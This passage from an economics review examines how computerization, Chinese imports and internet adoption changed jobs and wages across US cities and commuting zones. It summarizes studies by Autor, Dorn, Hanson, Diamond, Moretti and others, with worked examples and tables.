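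Autor attributes this to a change in the jobs available to workers without degrees. In 1980, cities offered them more middle-paid factory and office jobs than small towns did. Those jobs then disappeared fastest in cities, and more of the non-graduates there now do low-paid work, such as cleaning and serving food, that they could do almost anywhere.

A change in the mix of jobs can eliminate a city's wage advantage for non-graduates without any job paying less. Suppose clerks and factory workers earn $20 an hour everywhere and cleaners earn $12. If half of a city's non-graduates are clerks or factory workers and the rest are cleaners, they earn $16 on average. In a small town where only a quarter are clerks or factory workers, the average is $14. If clerical and factory work then shrinks to a fifth of non-graduate jobs in both places, both averages fall to $13.60.

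San Francisco and New York became much better places for people with degrees to earn a living, but many others lost the advantage they had once had there. The change was therefore more complicated than rich cities gaining and poor ones losing. Much of the work that disappeared was routine, as the 2003 task model defines it, although census records alone cannot separate the effect of computers from that of imports.

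Autor (2020) found that middle-paid urban jobs and urban wages declined far more among Black and Hispanic workers than among White workers, and most among Black men. Among people without four-year degrees, the urban wage premium fell between 1980 and 2015 by 12 to 16 percentage points for Black workers and by 5 to 7 for Latinos, but only slightly for White workers, according to Route Fifty's *Job Prospects In Cities Dim For Workers Without College Degrees, Study Finds* (2020). Black men were also the only group of urban graduates whose relative pay fell. Autor's explanation is that the Black middle class had depended more on skilled manual, clerical and government jobs than other workers with similar schooling.

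Diamond and Gaubert also find that the wage advantage for non-graduates in these places has shrunk since 2000, but by less than Autor finds. Non-graduates earned 2.6 per cent more in commuting zones where graduates tend to live than elsewhere in 1980, 3.9 per cent more in 2000 and 3.0 per cent more in 2017. Diamond and Gaubert group places by where graduates live, while Autor groups them by density, which may explain some of the difference.

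### Did living standards diverge as much as pay?

Diamond (2014) reports in *U.S. Workers' Diverging Locations* that the average college graduate earned 38 per cent more than the average high-school graduate in 1980, 57 per cent more in 2000 and 73 per cent more in 2011. But graduates were also moving to expensive cities. In 1980, rents were 4.5 per cent higher where the average graduate lived than where the average non-graduate lived, and by 2000 they were 7.7 per cent higher, according to Diamond and Gaubert.

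In *Real Wage Inequality*, Moretti (2013) adjusted pay using a separate price index for each city. The cost of living had risen more for graduates than for other workers, so the college wage gap grew significantly less in real terms than in dollars. Moretti concluded that inequality in wellbeing had also grown less than the dollar figures imply.

That further step depends on why graduates moved. If they went to San Francisco because the jobs were there, the high rent is a cost of taking the job, so it makes sense to subtract it from their pay. If they went because they liked the city, the rent pays for something they value, and subtracting all of it understates how well off they are. Moretti presents evidence that shifts in cities' relative demand for graduates drove much of the movement, which supports treating the rent as a cost.

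Diamond (2016), in *The Determinants and Welfare Implications of US Workers' Diverging Location Choices*, agrees that demand for labour started the movement, but adds that graduates then change the cities they move to. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The causes and consequences of US workers' diverging locations by skill*, Diamond attributes several improvements to a rising share of graduates: more shops, bars and restaurants, better schools, cleaner air and less property crime. These amenities attract more graduates and push rents up further, and the higher rents deter less educated workers more than graduates.

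Diamond and Gaubert's later figures fit this account. In 1980 graduates tended to live in places with dirtier air and more crime than non-graduates did, and violent crime was 10.4 per cent higher there. By 2017 the difference in violent crime had fallen to 1.5 per cent, and the places where graduates lived had cleaner air, less property crime and 10.7 per cent more gyms per person. Graduates also lived in places with longer commutes in 1980, but that difference has grown.

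Diamond valued amenities by modelling how people choose between cities with different wages, rents and amenities, and inferring from their choices what each group would pay for better amenities. For graduates, the gain from amenities outweighed the higher rents. The college wage gap grew by 50 per cent between 1980 and 2000, and Diamond estimates that inequality in wellbeing grew by at least 30 per cent more than the wage gap did.

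Moretti and Diamond can both be right about the same wages. Suppose cities A and B are identical at first. In both, graduates earn $25 an hour, other workers earn $20, and everyone's rent is $5 per hour worked. Later, all the graduates live in A, where they earn $36 and pay $10 in rent, and all the other workers live in B, where they earn $22 and pay $6. City A has also become a nicer place to live.

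| Dollars an hour | Graduate in A | Other worker in B | Gap now | Gap at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 36 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| Pay after rent | 26 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| The same, if A's amenities are worth $2 to graduates | 28 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| The same, if they are worth $6 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 5 |

The gap in pay grows by $9, but the gap after rent grows by only $5, as in Moretti's result. The gap in wellbeing grows by more than $9 only if graduates value city A's amenities at more than the extra $4 they pay in rent. If they value the amenities at $6, the gap grows by $11, as in Diamond's result, and if they value them at $2, it grows by $7.

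So the disagreement is about the value of amenities, which is much harder to observe than rent. A graduate may accept a high rent in Boston for the restaurants, or because a few years there will lead to better jobs later. If the same cities have better careers and better restaurants, an estimate of the restaurants' value may include some of the value of the careers. Willingness to pay also depends on income. A cleaner may care as much about clean air as a lawyer does but be unable to pay as much for it. Moretti's finding that real pay diverged less than nominal pay is therefore the more secure of the two, but it covers only what people can buy.

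When Kemeny and Storper subtracted rent from household income, the differences between commuting zones still shrank before 1980 and grew afterwards. Households in high-rent places have higher incomes at every level of education. The relationship between rent and income has barely changed since 1940 for graduates, but it has weakened considerably for households where nobody went beyond high school, so high-rent cities now compensate less educated workers poorly for the rent they pay.

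### Since 2000

Graduates kept moving apart from other workers after 2000, but more slowly and for different reasons. Diamond and Gaubert split each change into the part due to migration and the part that would have happened if nobody had moved. Between 1980 and 2000, graduates moved towards places with higher pay and higher rents, relative to other workers. From 2000 to 2017, they moved towards slightly cheaper places and places with better air and more amenities, again relative to other workers. Diamond and Gaubert know of no study that explains this shift.

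The gap in the college premium widened anyway, because in the places where graduates already lived, their wages rose by 0.8 per cent relative to other places, and other workers' wages fell by 0.7 per cent.

These figures for 2017 are averages of surveys from 2015 to 2019, so they predate the pandemic and the spread of remote work, which let more graduates live far from their jobs. Housing has also become less affordable. The median American house cost just over 3 times the median income in 1990 and 5.5 times in 2022, according to research that Goff cites. Goff calculates that in May 2026 the median house in the San Francisco Bay Area cost more than 10 times the local median income.

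## Computers in 722 local labour markets: the Autor and Dorn study

The 2003 task model did not include places, and its equations left out manual work. Autor and Dorn (2012) added both in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs*, which the American Economic Review published in 2013. They argue that computers pushed less educated Americans out of routine jobs and into service work, most of all in places that had specialized in routine work before computers arrived.

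Service occupations are jobs that involve helping or caring for people, such as cleaning, waiting at tables, guarding buildings and looking after children. They are a small part of the service sector, which also includes banks and telephone companies. Service occupations' share of American working hours fell from 10.7 per cent in 1950 to 9.9 per cent in 1980, then rose to 12.9 per cent by 2005. Among workers with no more than a high-school education, it rose from 12.9 to 19.8 per cent between 1980 and 2005. Other jobs that require little schooling declined over the same years. The share of hours worked by machine operators and assemblers, for example, fell from 9.9 to 4.6 per cent.

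Service jobs pay badly, but their hourly pay after inflation rose by 6.4 log points a decade, compared with 2.3 for machine operators and assemblers. When Autor and Dorn recalculated the change in employment as if service jobs had kept their 1980 share, much of the growth at the bottom of the wage scale disappeared. Explaining polarization therefore requires explaining why service jobs such as cleaning and waiting tables grew.

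### Why cheaper computers could mean more waiters

Autor and Dorn's model has two products, goods and services. "Goods" covers everything except in-person services, so it includes insurance policies as well as cars. Firms produce goods according to

Goods = L_a^(1−γ) × X^γ

where L_a is abstract labour, X is routine input and γ is the share of income from goods that goes to routine input. (In the 2003 equations, β was the share that went to nonroutine work.) Routine input comes from people and computers. In the 2003 model a computer was a perfect substitute for a routine worker, but here it is only a close one. Services need nothing but manual labour.

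In Autor and Dorn's model, graduates do abstract work, and less educated workers choose between routine work and manual service work. The less educated workers are equally good at manual work but differ in their ability at routine work. A worker of routine ability a earns a × w_r in a routine job and w_m in a service job, so those with ability below w_m/w_r choose services. With the spread of abilities that the model assumes, 39 per cent of less educated workers are in services when that ratio is 0.5, and 63 per cent when it is 1.

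Cheaper computers affect both wages. They hold w_r down because employers can use them in place of routine workers. They also make goods more plentiful, and the effect of this on w_m depends on consumers. If people will accept a better television instead of a meal out, demand for waiters barely grows. If they want more meals out as well, restaurants need more waiters and have to pay more to get them. Less educated workers end up in services if employers replace routine workers with computers more readily than consumers replace services with goods.

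Suppose γ is 0.5 and computers already supply nearly all routine input. Doubling the number of computers raises the output of goods by 41 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution between computers and routine workers is 1.25, w_r rises by 23 per cent before anyone changes jobs. If the elasticity between goods and services is 1, w_m rises by 41 per cent, and workers leave routine jobs for services. If that elasticity is 2, w_m rises by only 19 per cent, and workers leave services for routine jobs.

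The same elasticity, between goods and services, determines whether service workers' pay keeps up with graduates' pay in the model's long run. Service pay grows as fast as graduates' pay if the elasticity is 1, and faster if it is below 1. Between 1980 and 2005, pay in managerial, professional and technical jobs rose by 12.5 log points a decade, and service pay grew only about half as fast. Either the economy was still far from the model's long run, or consumers replace services with goods so readily that the elasticity is above 1.

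### Many regions instead of one

Autor and Dorn then divide this economy into regions. Goods travel freely between them, but people have to buy services where the workers are. Graduates can move between regions, but less educated workers cannot. All regions face the same falling price of computers, but they differ in γ because some specialize in industries that use a lot of routine input.

Employers in a region with a high γ gain the most from cheap computers and buy more of them, which makes abstract work there more productive. Graduates move in for the higher pay. As the region gets richer, services such as restaurants and childcare get more expensive, and graduates stop arriving once these higher prices cancel the advantage. Rents have this effect in Moretti's model. If computers kept getting cheaper forever, every graduate in Autor and Dorn's model would eventually live in the region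 with the highest γ. This result is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its likely size.

The model yields four predictions about places that start out with more routine work. Employers there should adopt more computers and cut more routine jobs. Less educated workers should shift further into services. Pay in dollars should grow more at both the top and the bottom. Graduates should move in. Autor and Dorn also expect an inflow of the least educated workers, drawn by the service jobs, although the model assumes those workers don't move.

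### Measuring how routine a place was

To test the predictions, Autor and Dorn needed a number for how much routine work each place did. They started from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles and gave every occupation an index:

routine intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Each term is the logarithm of a task score between 0 and 10. The scores come from the same five ratings as in the 2003 study, with the two routine ratings averaged into one score and the two abstract ratings into another. The index is high only when routine tasks outweigh both manual and abstract tasks. A clerk who scored 6 for routine tasks, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract would have an index of 1.1. A driver with scores of 2, 6 and 1 would have −1.1, and a manager with 3, 1 and 8 would have −0.98.

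Autor and Dorn ranked occupations by this index and classed the highest-ranked ones, which together employed a third of all workers in 1980, as routine. A commuting zone's routine employment share is the percentage of its workers in those occupations, so the average in 1980 was 33 per cent. The cut-off discards information, since an occupation just above it counts the same as one far above. But Autor and Dorn's main result hardly changed when they moved the cut-off to a quarter or to 40 per cent, dropped one of the routine ratings, or left abstract tasks out of the index.

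The routine share at the start of a decade could still be misleading. If a temporary boom filled a zone with clerks just before a census, their jobs would disappear when the boom ended, and a researcher might blame computers. To isolate the lasting part of the routine share, Autor and Dorn used the zone's industries in 1950 as an instrument. They multiplied each industry's share of the zone's 1950 employment by the percentage of that industry's workers in routine occupations in all other states, then added up the results. For example, if 30 per cent of a zone's workers were in insurance and 70 per cent in farming, and 60 per cent of insurance workers and 10 per cent of farm workers in other states did routine jobs, the predicted share would be 18 + 7 = 25 per cent.

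This prediction becomes less accurate over time. An extra percentage point of predicted routine share went with about one extra point of actual routine share in 1950, but only 0.27 points in 2000. Even then, the relationship was far too strong to be due to chance.

### What happened in the routine-intensive zones

The study's tests cover 722 commuting zones from 1980 to 2005. At the start, the share of jobs that were routine was about 7 percentage points higher in a zone at the 80th percentile of that share than in one at the 20th. The share then fell by 1.8 points more per decade in the 80th-percentile zone, enough to close about a quarter of the initial gap in a decade. Firms in routine-intensive zones also adopted personal computers substantially faster.

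Service jobs also grew faster in these zones. For each extra percentage point of routine share, the percentage of less educated workers in service occupations grew by an additional 0.19 points per decade. The difference between zones at the 80th and 20th percentiles of routine share was 1.4 points per decade, which is large compared with the national increase of about 2.8 points. Under the alternative definitions of routine work, the difference ranges from 1.3 to 1.6 points.

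Autor and Dorn also found that pay grew more at both ends of the scale in routine-intensive zones. The national figures for pay in the middle fit the model less well. Pay after inflation fell by 1.2 log points a decade in production and craft jobs, but in clerical and retail sales jobs, which are also routine, it rose by 7.3, slightly more than in service jobs. In the model, this can happen because the workers who leave routine jobs are the least able at them, which raises the average ability of those who stay. Average pay by occupation is therefore a poor guide to how computers changed the price of routine work. In the earlier example, when the share of less educated workers in services rises from 39 to 63 per cent, the average routine ability of the rest rises by a third. The wage for a given amount of routine work could then fall by a quarter without lowering the average routine worker's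 pay.

The results on education match Autor and Dorn's expectation of an inflow of both the most and the least educated workers. In a zone at the 80th percentile, the share of college graduates in the workforce grew by about 3.4 points more per decade than in a zone at the 20th, and the share of high-school dropouts by about 2 points more. The share of workers with only a high-school diploma grew by about 3.5 points less, and the share with some college by about 1.8 points less.

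Some of this might have happened without migration, if more local young people went to college. So Autor and Dorn also compared newcomers, who had lived in another state five years earlier, with other workers. Newcomers to routine-intensive zones were more likely to be graduates, relative to the existing workforce, than newcomers elsewhere. For high-school dropouts the estimate has the same sign but is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The migration evidence therefore supports the model's prediction about graduates better than the prediction about dropouts, which doesn't come from the model.

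### Offshoring, immigration and rich households

Employers can also send routine work abroad, so offshoring might have produced the same pattern. But some work that is easy to send abroad, such as interpreting X-rays, is not routine. Autor and Dorn rated occupations as easier to offshore the less they require face-to-face contact and presence on site. When they controlled for this, the routine share still predicted the growth of service jobs.

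Immigration alone does not seem to explain the growth in service jobs, although New York and Los Angeles had high routine shares and attract many immigrants. More immigrants with little schooling competing for service jobs would tend to lower service pay, but service pay rose. The link between routine work and service jobs also remained when Autor and Dorn controlled for the share of immigrants among less educated residents.

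A third possibility is that highly paid graduates, who are often short of time, hired more cleaners and ate out more. Autor and Dorn controlled for growth in pay at the top, and again the routine share kept its predictive power. This control is harder to interpret than the other two, because their model implies that graduates' pay rises most in routine-intensive places. Graduates' spending may be one way computers create service jobs, but it does not explain why clerical and factory jobs shrank in the same places.

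### Computers or Chinese imports?

Chinese imports also destroyed middle-paid jobs in some parts of the country, and they grew quickly while offices were computerizing. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The Geography of Trade and Technology Shocks in the United States*, found that the zones with the most routine work were mostly not the ones that competed most with China. If they had been the same zones, researchers could hardly have separated the effects of computers from those of imports.

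Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015), in *Untangling Trade and Technology*, then estimated the effects of trade and technology together. They measured each zone's exposure to trade by dividing the national rise in Chinese imports among zones according to their share of each industry's workers. If toy imports rise by $100 million, a zone with a tenth of the country's toy workers is allotted $10 million, or $500 per worker if it has 20,000 workers in all. Because American demand could also affect imports, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries as an instrument.

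The population-weighted correlation between this measure and the routine share was −0.02 in the 1990s and 0.01 from 2000 to 2007. Makers of furniture, toys, clothes and shoes clustered in parts of states such as Tennessee, Mississippi and North Carolina. Routine work was common in the factory towns around the Great Lakes and in the Southeast, but also in New York, Chicago, Dallas and Los Angeles, which had many office clerks.

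An extra $1,000 of imports per worker cut the share of working-age people with a job by 0.83 percentage points a decade. An extra percentage point in the share of jobs that were routine cut it by an estimated 0.21 points, but the standard error was 0.25, so the true effect may be zero. Autor, Dorn and Hanson conclude that imports reduced the number of local jobs, while computers mainly changed the kinds of jobs people did.

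The evidence on the total number of jobs is weaker than this conclusion implies. The gap in routine share between zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles was about 3.7 points, so 0.21 per point amounts to a loss of 0.8 points a decade. The same comparison for imports, a gap of about $1,100 per worker, gives a loss of 0.9 points. But the estimate for routine work is much less precise, and is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1. It also shrinks to a loss of only 0.2 points when imports are left out of the equation.

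Labour markets with a higher routine share lost significantly more routine jobs but showed no sign of losing abstract or manual ones. Imports reduced manual jobs as well as routine ones. Only about half of the manufacturing jobs lost to imports were on the production line, and most of the others were managerial, professional, technical or clerical.

Women fared worse than men under computerization. In routine-intensive zones, men lost routine jobs but gained abstract ones, while women lost more routine jobs without a similar gain. Women's employment rate therefore fell by 1.8 percentage points a decade in a zone at the 75th percentile of routine intensity, relative to one at the 25th.

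The kind of work affected also changed over time. The table shows how much each group of jobs changed per decade, in percentage points of the working-age population, for each extra point of routine share in the same sector.

| Jobs | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production jobs in manufacturing | −0.09 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Routine jobs outside manufacturing | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
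| Abstract jobs outside manufacturing | +0.26 | +0.07 | +0.10 |

All the estimates are statistically significant except the one for production jobs after 2000 and those for abstract jobs after 1990. Computers seem to have replaced factory workers mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, and office workers increasingly after that.

The routine share groups New York with factory towns on the Great Lakes, although their fortunes have differed greatly since 1980. Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured routine work separately inside and outside manufacturing and found almost no correlation between the two. Places with many routine office jobs gained managerial, professional and technical jobs quickly in the 1980s, when pay gaps between places grew most. Places with many routine factory jobs had no comparable gain within manufacturing. If computers helped some cities to pull ahead, they probably did so mainly through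 office work.

Some of the later losses in office jobs may be due to companies moving service work abroad. The import measure covers goods from China but not services, so if a bank moved its record-keeping to India, the lost jobs would count as an effect of technology. These estimates also have the missing intercept problem.

### Is the 1950 industry mix a good instrument?

Economists call an instrument that combines local industry shares with national figures for each industry a shift-share or Bartik instrument. For a long time, many used these instruments without stating the assumptions their results depended on. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two assumptions, either of which can justify the method. One is that the national figures are as good as random across many industries, as they would be if the government handed out subsidies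 by lottery. The other is that the local shares are unrelated to anything else that would have changed the outcome.

The lottery argument does not suit Autor and Dorn's instrument well. Their national figure is the percentage of an industry's workers who do routine jobs, which is a lasting feature of banking or steelmaking and comes with many other features of those industries. The case for the instrument therefore has to rest on the local shares. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Bartik Instruments*, argue that most studies using this kind of instrument depend on the shares in the same way. Their examples include Chinese imports and immigration, but the reasoning also applies to routine work. In effect, each industry's share supplies its own difference-in-differences comparison. For insurance, for example, the instrument requires that, without computers, service jobs would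 have grown after 1980 at the same rate in zones that had a lot of insurance in 1950 as in similar zones that had little.

Using industries from thirty years earlier solves only part of the problem. Events in the 1980s cannot have influenced which industries New York had in 1950, but New York was a financial centre in both periods. If finance boomed in the 1980s for some reason other than computers, such as deregulation, the boom could have raised pay at the top, attracted graduates and created work for waiters and cleaners, all of which are effects of computers in the model.

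Between 1950 and 1970, when hardly any workplace had a computer, routine-intensive zones did not gain service jobs faster than others. This supports the study's conclusion because it makes it less likely that these zones were already shifting towards service work before computers arrived. It does not rule out another new influence that arrived at the same time as computers.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that their estimates for routine work were much the same with and without the instrument, which suggests that temporary booms did not distort the results much. They point out that routine shares change slowly, so a zone's industries in 1950 still account for much of the difference between zones decades later. The instrument therefore relies on nearly the same comparison as the estimates without it, and does little to correct for lasting differences between places that the controls miss.

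### Did American jobs polarize at all?

The study also depends on occupations being categorized consistently from year to year, but the Census Bureau revises its categories. Lefter and Sand (2011), in *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, used two alternative methods to make the categories consistent. They found that employment shifted between occupations in very similar ways in the 1980s and 1990s, contrary to earlier research that had reported more polarization in the 1990s.

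Autor and Dorn accept that flaws in the standard categories could distort trends in a few low-wage occupations. They say that Dorn had identified them in 2009 and that their study uses corrected categories. Their account also doesn't depend on a sudden change in the 1990s. In their data, low-paid service jobs grew in every decade after 1980, while other low-paid jobs shrank. In the 1980s the losses outweighed the gains, so low-paid work declined overall, but from the 1990s the gains were larger.

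Hunt and Nunn (2022), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, found that the employment share of low-wage occupations trended upwards only from 2002 to 2012. They attribute its apparent growth before then to changes in the occupation codes. When they grouped workers by their own wages instead of by occupation, the top group grew strongly and the bottom group shrank slightly. They conclude that the timing rules out computers and automation as the cause of both rising wage inequality and polarization. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they name Autor and Dorn's study among those they dispute and say that 2002 is too late for the technology in question.

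This is a serious challenge to the national story, and Autor and Dorn's own figures partly support it. The share of hours in service occupations grew by 0.6 percentage points in the 1980s, 1.1 in the 1990s and 1.3 in just the five years after 2000. The challenge weakens the comparison between places less. A change in the codes applies to every commuting zone at once, so it would create a false link with routine work only if the recoded jobs were concentrated in routine-intensive zones. Service occupations are also a narrower group than low-wage occupations. They made up 47 per cent of employment in the lowest-paid fifth of jobs in 1980, so they could grow while the rest of that fifth shrank.

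Whether 2002 was too late depends on which use of computers is meant. Factory automation had already had most of its effect by then, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate that routine jobs outside manufacturing were lost fastest between 2000 and 2007. They infer the effect of computers from how much routine work a place had, and do not measure the computers themselves.

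## Which cities adopted computers and the internet, and who gained there

In *Labor Supply and Personal Computer Adoption*, Doms and Lewis (2006) measured the number of personal computers per employee in about 230 metropolitan areas, using surveys of tens of thousands of American workplaces that the marketing company Harte-Hanks conducted in the 1990s. They compared workplaces of similar size in the same detailed industry, so that a city would not score high merely because it had many banks. Even so, in 1990 the average workplace in San Francisco had 15.8 more PCs per 100 employees than the average one in Hickory, a furniture-making town in North Carolina. By 2000 the difference was 27.9.

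The share of workers with a college education accounts for about half of the variation between cities in PCs per employee. Doms and Lewis warn that such correlations can arise because firms buy more computers where they can easily hire people to use them, not only because computers raise demand for graduates, as economists had often concluded. To check this, they predicted each city's supply of graduates from the colleges and universities it had before PCs existed, and the relationship with PCs held. Older machines did not explain the differences either. Controlling for the mainframes and minicomputers that workplaces already had changed the figures for most cities by less than one PC per 100 employees.

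### Two technologies to choose from

*Should the PC be Considered a Technological Revolution?* (Beaudry, Doms and Lewis, 2010) turned this idea into a model. Firms in every city can make the same product in two ways. The old technology uses traditional capital. The new one uses PCs and, at any given wages, a higher ratio of graduates to other workers. Both kinds of capital cost the same everywhere, but graduates are cheaper where they are plentiful, so firms there have the most to gain from switching.

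What happens in a city depends on S, its ratio of graduates to other workers. If S is below a threshold φ_L, every firm keeps the old technology, and if S is above a higher threshold φ_H, every firm switches to the new one. In between, the city uses both. With σ again standing for the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, the log of graduates' relative pay rises by

- 0, if S is below φ_L
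- (1/σ) × (ln S − ln φ_L), if S is between the thresholds
- (1/σ) × (ln φ_H − ln φ_L), if S is above φ_H

Suppose σ is 2 and the thresholds are 25 and 49 graduates per 100 other workers. Suppose also that graduates in a city at the lower threshold earn twice as much as other workers there before PCs arrive. Four cities would then change as follows.

| Graduates per 100 other workers | Technology after PCs arrive | Graduates' relative pay before | Relative pay after |
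|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Old | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 30 | Both | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 42 | Both | 1.54 | 2.00 |
| 64 | New | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Graduates' relative pay rises most, by 40 per cent, in the city with the most graduates, but graduates remain cheapest there. Firms there adopted PCs because graduates were cheap, so a city that uses PCs heavily cannot have unusually expensive graduates. In the two cities that use both technologies, relative pay ends up the same. If more graduates arrive in one of them, firms shift more production to PCs instead of cutting graduates' pay. Sending more people to college would therefore not narrow the pay gap in such a city until the transition was over.

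If workers can move between cities in Beaudry and colleagues' model, educated cities attract still more graduates, because PCs keep graduates' pay from falling as more of them arrive. This would explain why graduates gathered where other graduates already lived, without relying on local entrepreneurs, as Berry and Glaeser's account does. But cities diverged in their shares of skilled people when "skilled" meant having a four-year degree, and not when it also included people with shorter post-school qualifications.

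### The test on 217 cities

Beaudry and colleagues tested the model on 217 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2000. They counted a person with some college but no four-year degree as half a graduate. They measured the return to education as the pay gap between people with exactly 16 and exactly 12 years of schooling, adjusted for experience, sex and other characteristics.

PCs were more common in cities where graduates had been plentiful and their pay had been low relative to other workers'. A city whose ratio of graduates to other workers was 10 per cent higher in 1980 had about 1.5 more PCs per 100 employees in 2000, or 1.1 more after controlling for its industries and population. A city whose college pay gap was 10 log points smaller in 1980 had 3.4 more PCs per 100 employees, or 1.9 more with the same controls.

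The return to education also rose more in these cities. By the typical estimate, a 10 per cent higher graduate ratio in 1980 added about 1 log point to the increase over the next twenty years. In 1980 graduates made up 44 per cent of workers in Tallahassee, Florida, and 16 per cent in Hickory. The estimate implies that the return grew by 14 log points more in a city like Tallahassee than in one like Hickory, a difference about as large as the average city's increase.

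In 1980 the return to college was lower in cities where graduates were plentiful, but by 2000 that relationship had disappeared. The return was also no higher in cities with more PCs. In a 2001 survey, the college pay gap was 15 points wider among people who used a computer at work than among those who did not. But when Beaudry and colleagues averaged the same survey by metropolitan area, they found no relationship between computer use and the pay gap.

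Some other feature of a city, such as an inventive business culture, might have attracted both graduates and PCs. To test this, the study takes the 151 of its cities covered by the 1940 census and splits their 1980 graduate ratio into its level in 1940, long before computers, and the change since then. If graduates had moved in anticipation of computers, the change should predict PC use much better than the 1940 level does, but the two predict it about equally well.

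They also used the share of 15- to 19-year-olds enrolled in school in 1880 to predict each city's graduate ratio a century later. Factory machinery competed with skilled artisans in 1880, so whatever made a city good at schooling probably did not also make it good at using machines. An enrolment rate 10 percentage points higher in 1880 went with a graduate ratio 4.5 per cent higher a century later. Using only the variation in the ratio predicted by 1880 enrolment, they estimated that a 10 per cent higher ratio raised PC use by 1.8 per 100 employees, with a standard error of 0.8. They concede that well-schooled cities could have built up some other advantage during the twentieth century, and that no historical instrument can rule this out.

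Cheaper trade between cities would have had similar effects on pay, because cities with many graduates would have specialized in industries that need them. But changes in cities' mix of industries amounted to only about 2 per cent of the initial differences in education between them. Scranton, Pennsylvania, one of the least educated cities, had one of the larger shifts towards graduate-intensive industries, while better-educated Tallahassee had one of the smallest. Trade also cannot easily explain why firms in the same industry used more PCs in educated cities.

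The model fits the return to education better than it fits the gaps in average pay between places. By Kemeny and Storper's measure, those gaps grew mainly in the 1980s, but most PCs arrived in the 1990s. The median metropolitan area had one PC for every six workers in 1990 and one for every two in 2000. Unless the first PCs mattered far more than the later ones, something else must have caused much of the divergence in the 1980s.

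Later figures also cast doubt on the prediction that the return to college can never become higher where graduates are plentiful. Diamond and Gaubert found that by 2000 the college premium was already higher where graduates tend to live, and that the difference then grew. Beaudry and colleagues note that this could happen if PCs became more productive as more local firms used them, an effect their basic model leaves out.

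### Routine cities or educated cities?

Autor and Dorn, who used the same computer data, found that PCs spread fastest in places with a lot of routine work. Both findings can be true. An office can buy a PC to replace a typist or to equip an engineer, and the data don't distinguish between the two uses. Many cities also had plenty of both kinds of work. If a city's jobs are 35 per cent routine, 35 per cent abstract and 30 per cent manual, and a farming area's are 25, 20 and 55 per cent, the city has a larger share of both routine and abstract work. Either share would correctly predict that the city buys more computers.

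The two explanations differ on what should happen in a factory town with many routine jobs and few graduates. Firms there should buy many PCs if they mainly want to replace routine workers, and few if they mainly want to equip graduates. Hickory had few PCs, but one town is weak evidence. Separating the two explanations would take a regression that includes measures of both routine jobs and graduates.

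Berger and Frey, in *Technology Shocks and Urban Evolutions*, suggest that cities with more routine work bought computers to replace workers, while cities with more abstract work used them in new kinds of jobs. They measured new work using job titles that had appeared since the previous edition of an official catalogue. The Dictionary of Occupational Titles gained 1,152 new titles between 1965 and 1977 and 830 between 1977 and 1991, and the census index gained 840 in the 1990s. Eight of the ten occupations with the highest share of new titles in that decade were directly connected with computers, including software engineers and database administrators.

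Census records give a worker's occupation but not the exact job title. Berger and Frey therefore assumed that workers were evenly spread across the titles within each occupation. For example, 80 per cent of the titles for computer systems analysts and scientists were new in 1991, so they treated 80 per cent of the people in that occupation as doing new work.

Among 363 cities compared, those with a lot of abstract work had a smaller share of workers in new jobs than other cities in the 1970s, but a larger share after 1980. Their populations, graduate shares and wages also grew faster after 1980 relative to other cities. Pottsville, which had depended on coal and textiles, was among the quickest to take up new work before 1980 and among the slowest afterwards. Champaign, Illinois, showed the opposite pattern and attracted companies such as IBM and Yahoo.

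The reversal is less clear among occupations than among cities. Agricultural and nuclear engineers top the list for the 1970s, although their work is hardly routine. Computer use also explains only about a quarter of the variation in new titles between industries in 2000, so many of the new jobs had other origins. A change in how officials named jobs is a less likely explanation for the reversal, because the 1970s and 1980s lists both come from the Dictionary.

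The new job titles help explain why the two kinds of city fared differently even though computers were common in both. They do not measure how many routine jobs disappeared there, so they cannot show whether a city's workers gained on balance.

### The business internet and 163 counties

Many people expected the internet to help remote places most, because it let firms there reach distant suppliers and customers cheaply. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, tested this with Harte-Hanks surveys of nearly 87,000 workplaces with more than 100 employees. They looked for what they call advanced internet, meaning at least two demanding uses such as online purchasing, customer service or technical support. They didn't count email and web browsing, which most businesses had by 2000. They compared wage growth between 1995 and 2000 across 2,743 counties.

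Across all counties, advanced internet use was weakly linked to wage growth. On average, 8.9 per cent of a county's workplaces used advanced internet, and that level of use was associated with an extra quarter of a percentage point of wage growth, over a period when wages grew by about 20 per cent. PCs per employee had no significant relationship with wage growth.

The link was much stronger in 163 counties that were already doing well. These counties had more than 150,000 people and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in industries that make or use a lot of information technology. In total, 42 per cent of Americans lived in them.

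| | The 163 counties | The other 2,580 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage growth, 1995–2000 | 28.6% | 20.5% |
| Part associated with advanced internet | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |

By this estimate, advanced internet accounts for more than half of the 8.1-point difference in wage growth. The effect depended on a county having several of these advantages together, and a highly educated workforce alone was not enough. In the study, published in the American Economic Review, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012) called it a puzzle that the internet had spread widely but substantial wage gains appeared in only 6 per cent of counties.

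The timing supports this interpretation. A county's internet use in 2000 is unrelated to its wages between 1991 and 1995. The association with faster growth in the 163 counties begins in 1996, just after businesses discovered the internet. The result also holds when Santa Clara, where wages rose by more than 80 per cent in five years, is excluded.

Forman and colleagues also tried several instruments. One was the number of programmers that a county's firms employed in other counties, since those programmers could help with adoption but had little direct influence on local wages. Most of these estimates were similar to the main ones, though some were imprecise.

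But the dot-com boom also happened in the late 1990s, and it could have raised pay in many of the same counties whether or not ordinary businesses there used the internet well. A test based on timing cannot separate the two effects. The 163 counties kept their gains until 2005, which is some evidence against a purely speculative boom, although they did not grow faster than other counties after 1999.

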